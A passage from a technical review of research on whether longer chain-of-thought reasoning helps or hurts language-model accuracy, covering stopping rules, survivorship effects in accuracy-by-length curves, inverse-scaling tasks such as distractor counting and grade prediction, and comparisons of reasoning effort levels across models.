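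In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026; a different Zhou) found far less harm from further reasoning. They worked mainly with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems mostly easier than AIME's, and estimated that even a perfect stopping rule would gain only about two percentage points there.

### Commitment and verdict

Zhou, Rong and Lin define two probabilities for a model that is partway through a reasoning trace. The commitment, $\pi$, is the probability that the model is right if it answers immediately. The verdict, $\Phi$, is the probability that its final answer is right if it continues reasoning. Stopping therefore changes expected accuracy by $\pi - \Phi$ compared with continuing. If we ignore the computation saved by stopping, the model should stop exactly when its commitment is higher than its verdict.

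Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first and 25% likely in the second. The model should stop in the first case, where continuing would lower its chance of being right from 75% to 50%, and continue in the second, where it would raise that chance from 25% to 50%. Someone who knew only the verdicts on the final answers, even exactly, could not tell the two cases apart.

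This is a practical problem because researchers often train detectors to predict whether a chain will end correctly, which is the verdict. Watching for a falling verdict doesn't help either. An exact forecast of the final result already accounts for everything further reasoning might do, including any damage. It is therefore a martingale and isn't expected to fall on average, even when continuing does harm. The chain with the 75% commitment could have a verdict of exactly 50% at every step until it finishes, while the model stands to lose 25 points of accuracy by continuing.

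The commitment can shift predictably because the answer it refers to may change. A coherent model can expect whatever answer it holds in ten minutes to be more likely to be right than its current one, even though it can't expect its credence in a fixed claim, such as "the answer is 12", to rise.

We can use this to write the gain from stopping in another way. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so commitment and verdict are equal. The verdict has no expected movement in the meantime, so the commitment has to close the whole gap:

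$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,E[\text{total change in commitment from step } t \text{ to the end}].$$

In the example, the 75% commitment will fall by 25 points on average and the 25% commitment will rise by 25. Continuing may be right even when individual steps do harm, as long as later steps are likely to do more good.

All of this applies to exact probabilities. Zhou, Rong and Lin also trained small classifiers to estimate the commitment and the verdict from a model's internal activity, and the estimated verdict moved about as predictably as the estimated commitment. They couldn't tell whether the classifiers were inaccurate or lacked some of the chain's history. Their main results therefore come from making the model answer and checking the answers, not from these estimates.

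### Which chains are still running

A common piece of evidence for overthinking is a curve of accuracy against reasoning length that rises and then falls. If each point averages only the chains still running at that length, the curve can fall without any answer getting worse.

Suppose a model is working on four problems, and after 1,000 tokens its current answers to three of them are right, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the chains with right answers then finish. At 2,000 tokens, the two chains still running have the same answers as before, one right and one wrong. The curve, which counts only running chains, has dropped from 75% to 50%, although none of the four answers has changed.

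Zhou, Rong and Lin separate the two effects exactly. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if a chain's answer at $T$ tokens is right and 0 if it's wrong, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over the chains still running at $T$. For a later point $T'$, write $\overline{A}(T)$ and $\overline{A}(T')$ for the averages over only those chains that last until $T'$. Then $M(T')$ is the same as $\overline{A}(T')$, and adding and subtracting $\overline{A}(T)$ gives

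$$M(T') - M(T) = \big[\overline{A}(T') - \overline{A}(T)\big] + \big[\overline{A}(T) - M(T)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the same chains at two points, so it measures how the extra reasoning changed their answers. The second is the difference, at the earlier point, between the chains that kept going and the whole group. In the example, the first bracket is 50% − 50% = 0 and the second is 50% − 75% = −25 points.

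They then applied this to real chains. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished chain, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer, while the original chain continued undisturbed. The table gives the results between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on the harder MATH-500 problems, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. All figures are percentage points.

| Model | Change in accuracy among running chains | Change within the same chains | Change in which chains remain |
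|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, longer budget | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the chains that kept going became more accurate. Where accuracy among running chains fell, it was because chains on easy problems had finished early with correct answers, so those still running were on harder problems. The last row is less certain. Its 95% interval for the change within chains runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so a small loss at long budgets is possible.

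Stronger models also reason longer on problems they find hard. *OckBench* reports that token use generally rises with problem difficulty across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, on a set of logic puzzles, GPT-5 wrote 86% more tokens on average when its answer was wrong than when it was right, and o3 wrote 67% more. In a simple comparison, a model's long traces will therefore be wrong more often than its short ones, whether or not the length causes the errors.

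*OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's models often used a very large number of tokens on problems they almost never solved, so many of the longest traces were never going to succeed.

### Does this explain the fall on AIME?

Problem difficulty explains part of the evidence in *When More Thinking Hurts*. To check that their results weren't caused by adding "Wait", Zhou, Ling and colleagues also ran R1-32B without forcing it to reason for longer. It got 71.9% of problems right when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it wrote more than 12,000. But the long traces came mostly from hard problems, so we'd expect a gap like this even if longer reasoning never spoiled an answer.

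Each point on the main AIME curve, by contrast, covers the same 60 problems, because every problem had to run to every budget. A change in which chains remain therefore can't have caused the drop after 12,000 tokens. But the drop is only 0.9 points, or about half a problem, since one problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a drop of about five questions.

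The counts of changed answers are harder to use. Each count is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the number of changes from right to wrong grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where it should be zero. The counts can't be for single steps either, because 60 problems can't produce 83 changes in one step. Accuracy also rose by two points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, although the counts imply that the model lost more right answers than it gained there. The accuracy curve is probably more reliable, and it shows a long plateau with a slight dip at the end.

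Some of that dip may be due to the method, because adding "Wait" makes the model continue after it has decided that it's done. A model might well do badly when it is repeatedly made to reconsider its answer, but that is weak evidence about how a model does when it decides for itself when to stop.

The transcripts do contain cases of harmful overthinking. Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong, and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one counting problem, R1-32B had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had decided that it might have overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. We can't tell from these examples how often this happens, or how many wrong answers the same kind of reconsidering corrects.

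### Continuing from a right answer

To find out how often continuing loses a right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin took every chain in which the 1.5B model gave a right answer at any checkpoint up to 2,048 tokens. They ran four new continuations from the first such checkpoint in each chain, 379 starting points in all. They chose these points without looking at how the original chains ended. Starting only from chains that ended wrong would have selected the cases where continuing does most harm.

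The model's current answer was right at all 379 points, so further reasoning could not improve accuracy. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the points, all four continuations ended with the right answer. At least two continuations lost the right answer at 13 points, including three points where all four did.

The losses also came mostly from particular problems. At 12 of the points, the original chain had ended wrong, and new continuations from those points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. In a separate run with eight chains for each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the cases where a chain was right early and wrong at the end. A model that could recognise those problems would have good reason to stop early on them, and there would be almost no risk in continuing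 on the rest.

That run also shows the gains from continuing. Of its 2,936 chains, 2,089 had a right answer at an early checkpoint, and 100 of those ended wrong. The other 847 had no right answer at an early checkpoint, and 249 of those ended right. Longer reasoning therefore lost about 5% of right answers and corrected about 29% of wrong ones. By Yang and colleagues' formula, at those rates it should help any model that starts below about 86% accuracy. Here 71% of chains had a right answer early on and 76% finished with one. This comparison favors stopping early, because it counts a chain as right early on if *any* of its early answers was right.

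Part of the gain probably comes from models catching their own mistakes. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the reasoning of 15 small open models, some trained to reason at length and some not. When the reasoning on a MATH-500 problem contained a detectable failure, the models trained to reason at length still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the others.

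They also ran Qwen3-4B eight times on each of 250 MATH-500 problems, so that they could compare traces on the same problem. With its thinking mode on, traces in which the model corrected itself were 27 points more accurate than traces in which it didn't. Zhou, Ling and colleagues had found the opposite among R1-32B's long traces, where those containing phrases like "let me reconsider" were 12% less accurate, but they were comparing across problems, and hard problems give a model more to reconsider. (GPT-4o could see the right answer when it labelled the traces in Nyandwi and colleagues' study, which may have made it readier to describe a successful change as a correction.)

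### A planted mistake

Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of their starting points, they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning in which the model seemed to admit an error and named a specific wrong answer as correct. Where possible, they used a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem in another run.

When the model had to answer immediately after this hint, it was right only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. Continuing therefore raised accuracy by about 61 points, and the hint barely affected the final answer even though it had sharply reduced the accuracy of the immediate one. Presumably the model could check the hint against its earlier working, which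 was still in its context.

A vaguer interruption, which said only that an earlier step was wrong and the solution needed redoing, had very little effect. The model was right 91.7% of the time if it had to answer immediately and 95.8% if it continued reasoning.

The experiment shows why judging from the current answer alone can be risky. A model that has just changed its answer may have made an error that it is about to correct, and if it stopped there, it would be acting on the worst answer in the chain.

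### Picking the first right answer in hindsight

Caldarella and colleagues gained 33 points on AIME by stopping earlier, which is puzzling if continuing does so little harm. Their rule stops at the first correct answer, which can only be identified with an answer key. They say that nobody could use the rule in practice, and present it as a measure of how much accuracy models lose by continuing. But it also counts lucky guesses as correct answers.

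Suppose we interrupt a chain ten times before it finishes. Each time, the model has only a 20% chance of giving the right answer, and to keep things simple these chances are independent. If it continues to the end, it has a 50% chance of being right. Stopping at any of the ten points we might choose in advance would cost 30 points of accuracy. But the chance that at least one of the eleven answers is right is

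$$1 - 0.8^{10} \times 0.5 \approx 0.95,$$

so the hindsight rule would score about 95%. It would seem to show that the model loses 45 points by overthinking, when in fact continuing was the right choice every time.

Answers from neighbouring cuts in a real trace follow almost the same text, so they aren't independent, which makes the effect smaller. But Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 372 steps, so the rule had hundreds of chances to find a right answer. A model switching between two or three candidate answers will probably give the right one at some point, even if its reasoning doesn't yet support that answer over the others.

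Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common in multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few options. They found that, among problems a model had solved at some cut, it later lost the right answer in 24% of free-form questions but only 11% of multiple-choice ones. This is good evidence against blind guessing, but it doesn't rule out wavering between a few plausible candidates, which can happen in either format. The two formats also contained different questions. If the free-form ones were harder or led to longer traces, models would have had more chances to hit on a right answer and then lose it.

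Using one model and one set of visual mathematics problems, they also checked whether the first right answer still came at a similar point when they changed the random seed, the wording that made the model answer, or the model that extracted the answer. The ranking of problems by how much reasoning they needed stayed very similar, so some problems reliably produce early right answers. Qwen3 also got 25% of AIME problems right with no reasoning, which can't be luck because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. These checks don't establish whether a model that gave a right answer at a particular cut would repeat it if asked again.

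### Asking more than once

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 traces per question from six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from every cut. The share of correct answers at a cut estimates the commitment there, so a single lucky answer affects the result much less. They then compared the cut with the highest share in each trace against the end of the trace.

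Accuracy fell from the best cut to the end of the trace by an average of 1.8 points on MATH-500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on a set of coding problems and 17.0 on GPQA Diamond. The MATH-500 figure is close to what Zhou, Rong and Lin found with smaller models. The AIME figure is far below the 33 points in *Thinking Past the Answer*, although the models and some of the problems were different. Most of the later steps didn't change accuracy. Among those that did, falls became more common relative to rises as the traces went on.

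Even these figures may be too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates still tends to overstate the true value. Suppose a model's commitment is exactly 50% throughout a trace, and we estimate it from 16 answers at each of 30 cuts. The highest of the 30 estimates will be about 75% on average, so we'd measure a fall of 25 points even though nothing had changed. The error is much smaller when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, since its 16 answers then mostly agree. This may partly explain why the measured loss is so low on MATH-500, which these models find easy, and so high on GPQA Diamond.

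Guan and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy could improve if the stopping point were chosen in hindsight, under different restrictions. Full reasoning averaged 72.3% across the four sets of problems. Choosing the best cut separately for each trace raised this to about 81%. Choosing one token limit for each question and applying it to all 16 traces raised it to about 76%, and choosing only between full reasoning and none raised it to about 73%. A choice that covers 16 traces benefits less from luck in any one of them, but it also can't respond to real differences between traces, which are large. The best accuracy a well-informed stopping rule could reach is therefore probably below 81%, but we can't say how far below.

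Zhou, Rong and Lin's estimate of the gain from perfect stopping also relies on the answer key. Their rule stops each chain at its first correct checkpoint, which gained 1.8 points with the 1.5B model and 2.5 with the 7B model. But with a checkpoint every 512 tokens and a limit of 4,096, the rule had at most eight chances per chain to find a correct answer. When they halved the spacing on a sample of 240 chains, the number that were right early and wrong at the end rose from five to seven, because the closer spacing caught two brief correct answers missed before.

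The difficulty of the problems may matter as well as the number of checks. A test of 120 chains on the 2024 AIME found no harmful overthinking, but only 12 of those chains ever reached a right answer that they could then lose. A true rate of harmful overthinking as high as 25% among such chains is compatible with that result. The main finding therefore holds for problems of about MATH-500's difficulty, and the rate on much harder problems is still unknown.

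### Rules for stopping early

A model can only use a stopping rule that works without the answer key. One popular rule is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for several steps. Caldarella and colleagues tried it with multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Accuracy was 66.5% with full reasoning, 64.3% when the models stopped after five unchanged steps, and 63.2% when they stopped after two. The share of cases in which a model had been right and ended up wrong rose from 10.1% with full reasoning to 18.4% with the five-step rule and 14.1% with the two-step rule. The rule sometimes stopped a model after it had abandoned a correct answer but before it could return to it.

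Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed 44 versions of stopping rules, both published ones and their own, on held-out chains from the 1.5B model. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Accuracy was 77.3% with full reasoning, 65.5% when stopping after two checkpoints in a row agreed, and 74.5% with their own rule, which tries to detect that a chain is getting worse. They had to run other people's rules on answers taken every 512 tokens, which may have put some of those rules at a disadvantage.

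Zhou, Ling and colleagues had more success with a rule based on hesitation, changes of answer and falling confidence. It kept 97% of R1-32B's peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, but accuracy still fell slightly.

Saving computation is the better argument for stopping early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Writing those tokens does little harm to accuracy, at least on problems like those in MATH-500, and the model usually can't identify them in advance.

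### Evidence from larger models

Nearly all of these experiments used small, open or multimodal models. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the other mathematics experiments had about 32 billion. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on the strongest commercial models, because the companies hide the raw reasoning that outsiders would need to cut at a chosen point. Outsiders can only run the model again at a different effort setting, which produces a new chain of reasoning instead of continuing an old one.

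Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and agent tasks. Higher effort sometimes failed on problems that lower effort had solved, but this was less apparent on the mathematics and science questions than on the agent tasks. At medium effort, for example, the open model Inkling solved 21 GPQA questions that it had failed at low effort, but failed five that it had solved. The researchers counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, so Inkling may have solved some of those five by luck at low effort.

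*Argo-Bench* (2026) found that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort on data-analysis tasks for agents, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Qwen 3.8 Max has a shorter context window than the others, so it can work with less text at once, and it was the only model that ran out of space. Longer reasoning fills that space sooner, so a model can lose accuracy at high effort without having replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

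## Counting, grade prediction and logic puzzles: tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On MATH-500, a small model that kept reasoning lost only about 5% of the right answers it had reached early on. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy more. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They found inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, on counting questions, grade predictions and logic puzzles, but how often they found it depended a lot on how they varied the length.

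### Who chooses the length

In one design, the researchers set how long the model should reason. They told Claude and open models to think for about a given number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and added in capitals that the model must use all of them. For the condition with no reasoning, they switched thinking off. Thinking can't be switched off in OpenAI's models, so the researchers ran those at low, medium and high effort instead. Models didn't hit the requested lengths exactly, but they wrote more when asked for more.

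In the other design, the model chooses how long to reason. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget and sampled five answers to each question. They ranked each question's answers by length, then compared accuracy across all questions at each rank, from shortest to longest.

Both designs rule out the explanation that longer responses simply contain more of the hard questions, as the chains still running on MATH-500 did. The first design includes every question at every budget, and the second takes one answer per question for each length rank. But in the second design, whatever made an individual attempt long might also have made it wrong.

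### Two pieces of fruit

In a typical counting question, the model has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The model must say how many fruits it has. There were 2,500 questions like this, each with one to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics, and the answer was always 2.

With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. Its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its budget grew, and fell similarly from the shortest to the longest free samples. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from about 70% in its shortest free samples to about 30% in its longest, but it showed no clear trend under requested budgets.

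Telling a model to use its whole token budget might make it generate unnecessary reasoning, so Gema and colleagues also ran the experiment telling models they didn't have to use it all. The Claude models still got worse at counting as the budget grew.

Opus 4 started with almost no wrong answers, and longer reasoning made 10–15% of its right answers wrong. But high initial accuracy alone isn't enough to cause a drop. Gema and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three standard sets of school arithmetic problems, which models can usually solve with little or no reasoning. The models' accuracy hardly changed with the reasoning budget.

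The subject of the distractors seems to matter. When Gema and colleagues used snippets of Python code instead of mathematics, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3 improved with larger reasoning budgets but stayed below Opus 4's reduced accuracy. When they used philosophical musings about fruit, remarks about cognitive biases, or claims that 90% of models think the total is 4, accuracy dropped by two points at most. They also found no real trend on GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Those sentences are easy to understand and give the model nothing difficult to work out, whereas a probability riddle or a piece of code looks like a problem to solve. The models also wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on the arithmetic problems, so perhaps their reasoning was too short for accuracy to fall.

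The traces fit this. Models typically considered the distractors first, then the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and answered incorrectly. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible for most exam questions.

In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues added distractors to 11 existing benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a distractor written to resemble the question lowered the accuracy of a later version of R1 from 76.0% to 41.4%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 4.5 points. When models worked as agents, with tools such as retrievers and calculators, the extra work raised accuracy on clean questions but lowered it on questions with distractors. Lee and colleagues think the agents treated the distractors as evidence and carried them into later steps.

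### Paradoxes in disguise

Another set of counting questions imitates famous puzzles. For example, if there's a 50.7% chance that at least two people share a birthday in a room of *n* people, how many rooms are there? The answer is one, because the question mentions "a room". Opus 4 and R1 did worse on these questions as their budgets grew. Their traces typically began with a comparison to the Birthday Paradox, or whichever puzzle the question imitated, and then applied that puzzle's complicated solution.

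Adding distractors lowered accuracy on the fruit questions but tended to raise it on the disguised paradoxes under requested budgets, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so models answered the question in front of them. This is decent evidence that recognising the puzzle lowers accuracy. R1 may have made the same mistake on the car-wash question.

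Models also recall the wrong solution when they barely reason. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered with thinking off and got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. If a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

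Longer reasoning may help a model correct a quick answer that it recalled from a familiar puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompts asking for thinking or structured reasoning reliably raised accuracy, although models still did worse than on the originals. When a question only looks familiar, the effect of more reasoning may therefore depend on the model's first answer. If it starts with the stock answer, it has time to notice how the puzzle was changed, but if it starts by answering the question as written, it may notice the resemblance and switch to the stock answer.

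### Predicting a student's grade

Grade prediction is closer to ordinary work. The model predicts a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Gema and colleagues used 500 students from a public dataset and measured the typical size of the error. In that dataset, study hours correlate with grades at 0.73, and the other features predict grades less well.

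With thinking off, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As the reasoning budget grew, they followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and the errors got larger. This probably happens because a model that thinks longer about a student comes up with more factors that could plausibly affect grades, but has no data showing how much weight each one deserves.

Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their real grades largely fixed the problem. Every model's errors shrank, and longer reasoning stopped increasing them in every model except o3-mini. Judging by the traces, the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on those. With examples to compare against, a model could reason for longer and still rely on the factors that predict grades.

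### Logic puzzles, where the two designs disagree

In a zebra puzzle, several people each have a job, a pet, a house and so on, and the solver works out who has what from a list of clues. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8. They estimated that filling in the largest grid takes about 6,400 tokens, even without mistakes or backtracking, so we wouldn't expect a quick answer to be good, as we would for the fruit questions.

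As the requested reasoning budget increased, all three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall, though Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. No model clearly got worse. In samples with no requested budget, all nine models were less accurate when their answers were longer.

The table shows how many models had each trend on the five main tasks. Gema and colleagues counted a rise or fall only if it exceeded a minimum size and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

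| Task | Requested budgets: fell / rose / no clear trend | Free samples: fell / rose / no clear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics | 3 / 3 / 3 | 7 / 0 / 2 |
| Counting with irrelevant Python code | 3 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Grade prediction without examples | 4 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Grade prediction with examples | 1 / 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 / 8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 / 4 / 5 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

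When the researchers set the reasoning length, accuracy fell in 11 of the 45 cases and rose in another 11. When the models set it, accuracy fell in 21 cases and never clearly rose.

Gema and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to wander when it decides how long to reason, and that a fixed budget may keep it focused. That is possible, but we'd also expect this pattern if longer reasoning did no harm and attempts that went wrong simply took longer.

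Suppose a model takes a wrong turn in 40% of its attempts at a puzzle. Attempts without a wrong turn are short, and 90% of them end with the right answer. Attempts with a wrong turn are long, because the model has to find its mistake, and 40% of them end with the right answer. If we sample five attempts and rank them by length, the longest contains a wrong turn 92% of the time and the shortest 1% of the time. Accuracy falls from 89% for the shortest to 44% for the longest.

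Now suppose that only 10% of the long attempts would be right if we stopped them where the short ones finish. Accuracy would be 58% if we stopped every attempt there and 70% if we let every attempt finish. The ranking shows a drop of 45 points on a puzzle where longer reasoning raises accuracy by 12 points. A model that notices its trace getting long should therefore lower its confidence in its eventual answer but keep reasoning.

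The zebra puzzle traces look a lot like this. In the shortest ones, the model worked through the clues systematically. It tried one hypothesis after another in the longest and second-guessed earlier deductions, particularly when trying to resolve a contradiction. Contradictions often come from an earlier mistake.

### Does the length itself do harm?

*Re²* (2026) looked at the same problem with far more samples, 128 per question. In its case analysis, long answers typically came from an early critical mistake, such as following the wrong solution path, and the model seldom recovered however much more it wrote. The paper also cut traces short and had the model continue from the cut. The longer the prefix, the more often the continuations did much worse than a fresh attempt. This suggests that, besides stopping or continuing, a model could start again.

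The number of words seems to have very little effect on accuracy by itself. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan but differed in length. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at about −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the relationship nearly disappeared in independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500.

However, a failed attempt can still hurt the answer after the model has abandoned it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of a trace spent on failed attempts predicted errors better than the trace's length did. Removing those attempts from a trace improved accuracy. Since the question stayed the same, the failed attempts can't just have been a sign that it was hard. The misleading material, rather than the added length, lowered accuracy.

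Asking a model to reason more can also make it worse at recognising when it lacks the information to answer a question. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Models recognised the unanswerable ones 77.1% of the time when asked to answer directly, 66.5% with the mildest instruction to reason, and 62.1% with the strongest. Most of the drop came from asking them to reason at all. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed.

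Requested budgets are the more relevant test for a model deciding whether to think longer, because they vary the length directly. In that test, longer reasoning makes the Claude models worse at counting fruit among riddles, and makes Opus 4 and a few others worse at predicting grades without examples. Wrong turns in individual attempts can't explain the grade results either, since fewer models got worse at that task when they chose their own lengths. The evidence is much weaker for the decline on zebra puzzles and for R1's fall from 70% to 30%, because both appear only when the model chooses the length.

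*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared attempts at the same question and found that length was related to accuracy mainly on questions the model solved sometimes, rather than always or never. On these questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts, and much shorter attempts were also less accurate.

### When the quick answer lacks a step

Models can also need longer reasoning to count. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, for instance 22 of one and 18 of the other. A model can solve the task by keeping a running tally from 0, adding 1 for one letter and subtracting 1 for the other, and checking whether the final total is positive or negative.

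Xue and colleagues made two copies of each conversation at the last letter. The model answered immediately in one copy and after thinking in the other, so both answers followed the same history, although some of the models also used different sampling settings in the two modes. Immediate answers were generally about as good as guesses. Answers after thinking were better at every sequence length tested.

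Xue and colleagues also measured how much each position in the sequence influenced the answer. In a correct tally, every letter counts equally. Immediate answers depended mostly on the last few letters, a little on the first, and hardly at all on the middle. After the models reasoned, all positions had nearly equal influence. In the traces they inspected, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts, and used those counts to answer. This suggests that the tally didn't exist until the model wrote it out. It also explains why the models wrote much more when there were more letters but only slightly more when the two counts were closer.

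When models played ten games in a row without thinking and were told after each one whether they had been right, they got worse but became more confident.

The two counting studies are compatible because only one of the tasks requires a tally. A model can answer that an apple and an orange make two without keeping count, so longer reasoning can only introduce errors. A quick answer about 40 letters spread over 40 turns skips the counting that the question requires. *HoloCount* (2026) found that thinking also helped Qwen3.5 models of every tested size count objects in images, a task that often requires listing and filtering them.

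Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, measured the gains over a wider range of work. GIM is a set of 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning with everyday knowledge. One is the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with weight limits added that make the textbook solution fail. Patel and colleagues estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model at each thinking level. Leaving aside differences between graders, the log-odds of a model's score on a problem is roughly

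$$a(\theta - b),$$

where $b$ is the problem's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is 1, raising $\theta$ by 0.92 takes an expected score of 50% to about 72%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both improved between low and high effort, GPT-5.4 by 0.62. Gains levelled off at the highest effort settings, where GPT-5.4 Pro improved by only 0.012 from high to extra high, well within the margin of error.

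From low to medium effort, the average gain was largest on spatial and intuitive problems (0.42), followed by procedural and quantitative (0.37 each) and logical problems (0.31). Problems about following constraints gained only 0.17. From medium to high, logical problems gained most (0.26), while spatial problems and those relying on world knowledge gained only 0.12 or 0.13. So some kinds of problem get most of their benefit from a little reasoning, while logical problems keep benefiting from more.

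In GIM, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at the highest effort setting failed, typically because the answer came back empty or cut off. If these failures count as zeros, the model's average is lower at the highest setting than at the high setting. Patel and colleagues instead treat them as missing data, which makes sense for measuring ability, and the highest setting then scores better. But a user who needs an answer gets nothing from those attempts, so a model choosing an effort level should count them as zeros.

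Longer reasoning can't fully make up for a failure to get the right evidence from an image. The models had this problem on *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has 85 questions that require looking carefully at an image. Going from no reasoning to very high effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 didn't improve its accuracy.

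### Newer models

The evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from related tasks and is mixed. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images of apparatus such as driven pendulums. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. At high effort, Gemini therefore missed at least 15 of the 31 questions it had got right at low effort. Sol's results also varied by apparatus, rising from 40% to 100% on the pendulums and falling from 70% to 50% on a task about stress patterns in a loaded material. That fall could easily be chance, since it is a difference of two attempts out of ten. *CaveBench* suggests that a model at high effort may notice more details in an image, misread some of them, and build the misreadings into its later reasoning. If so, Gemini has the same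 kind of problem as Opus 4 had with the riddles.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested scientific judgment in agents that run experiments, and preregistered its comparison of effort levels. On 66 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges for its estimates contained the true value 62% of the time at default effort. At maximum effort, this rose to 99% of submitted answers, or 93% if unsubmitted answers count as misses. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time at default effort, and higher effort made no clear difference to their quality.

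These results suggest that longer reasoning can still lower accuracy in some current models, at least on questions about images. We can't tell from them whether the newest Claude models would still miscount two pieces of fruit.

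## Majority votes: deferring to many samples instead of one long chain

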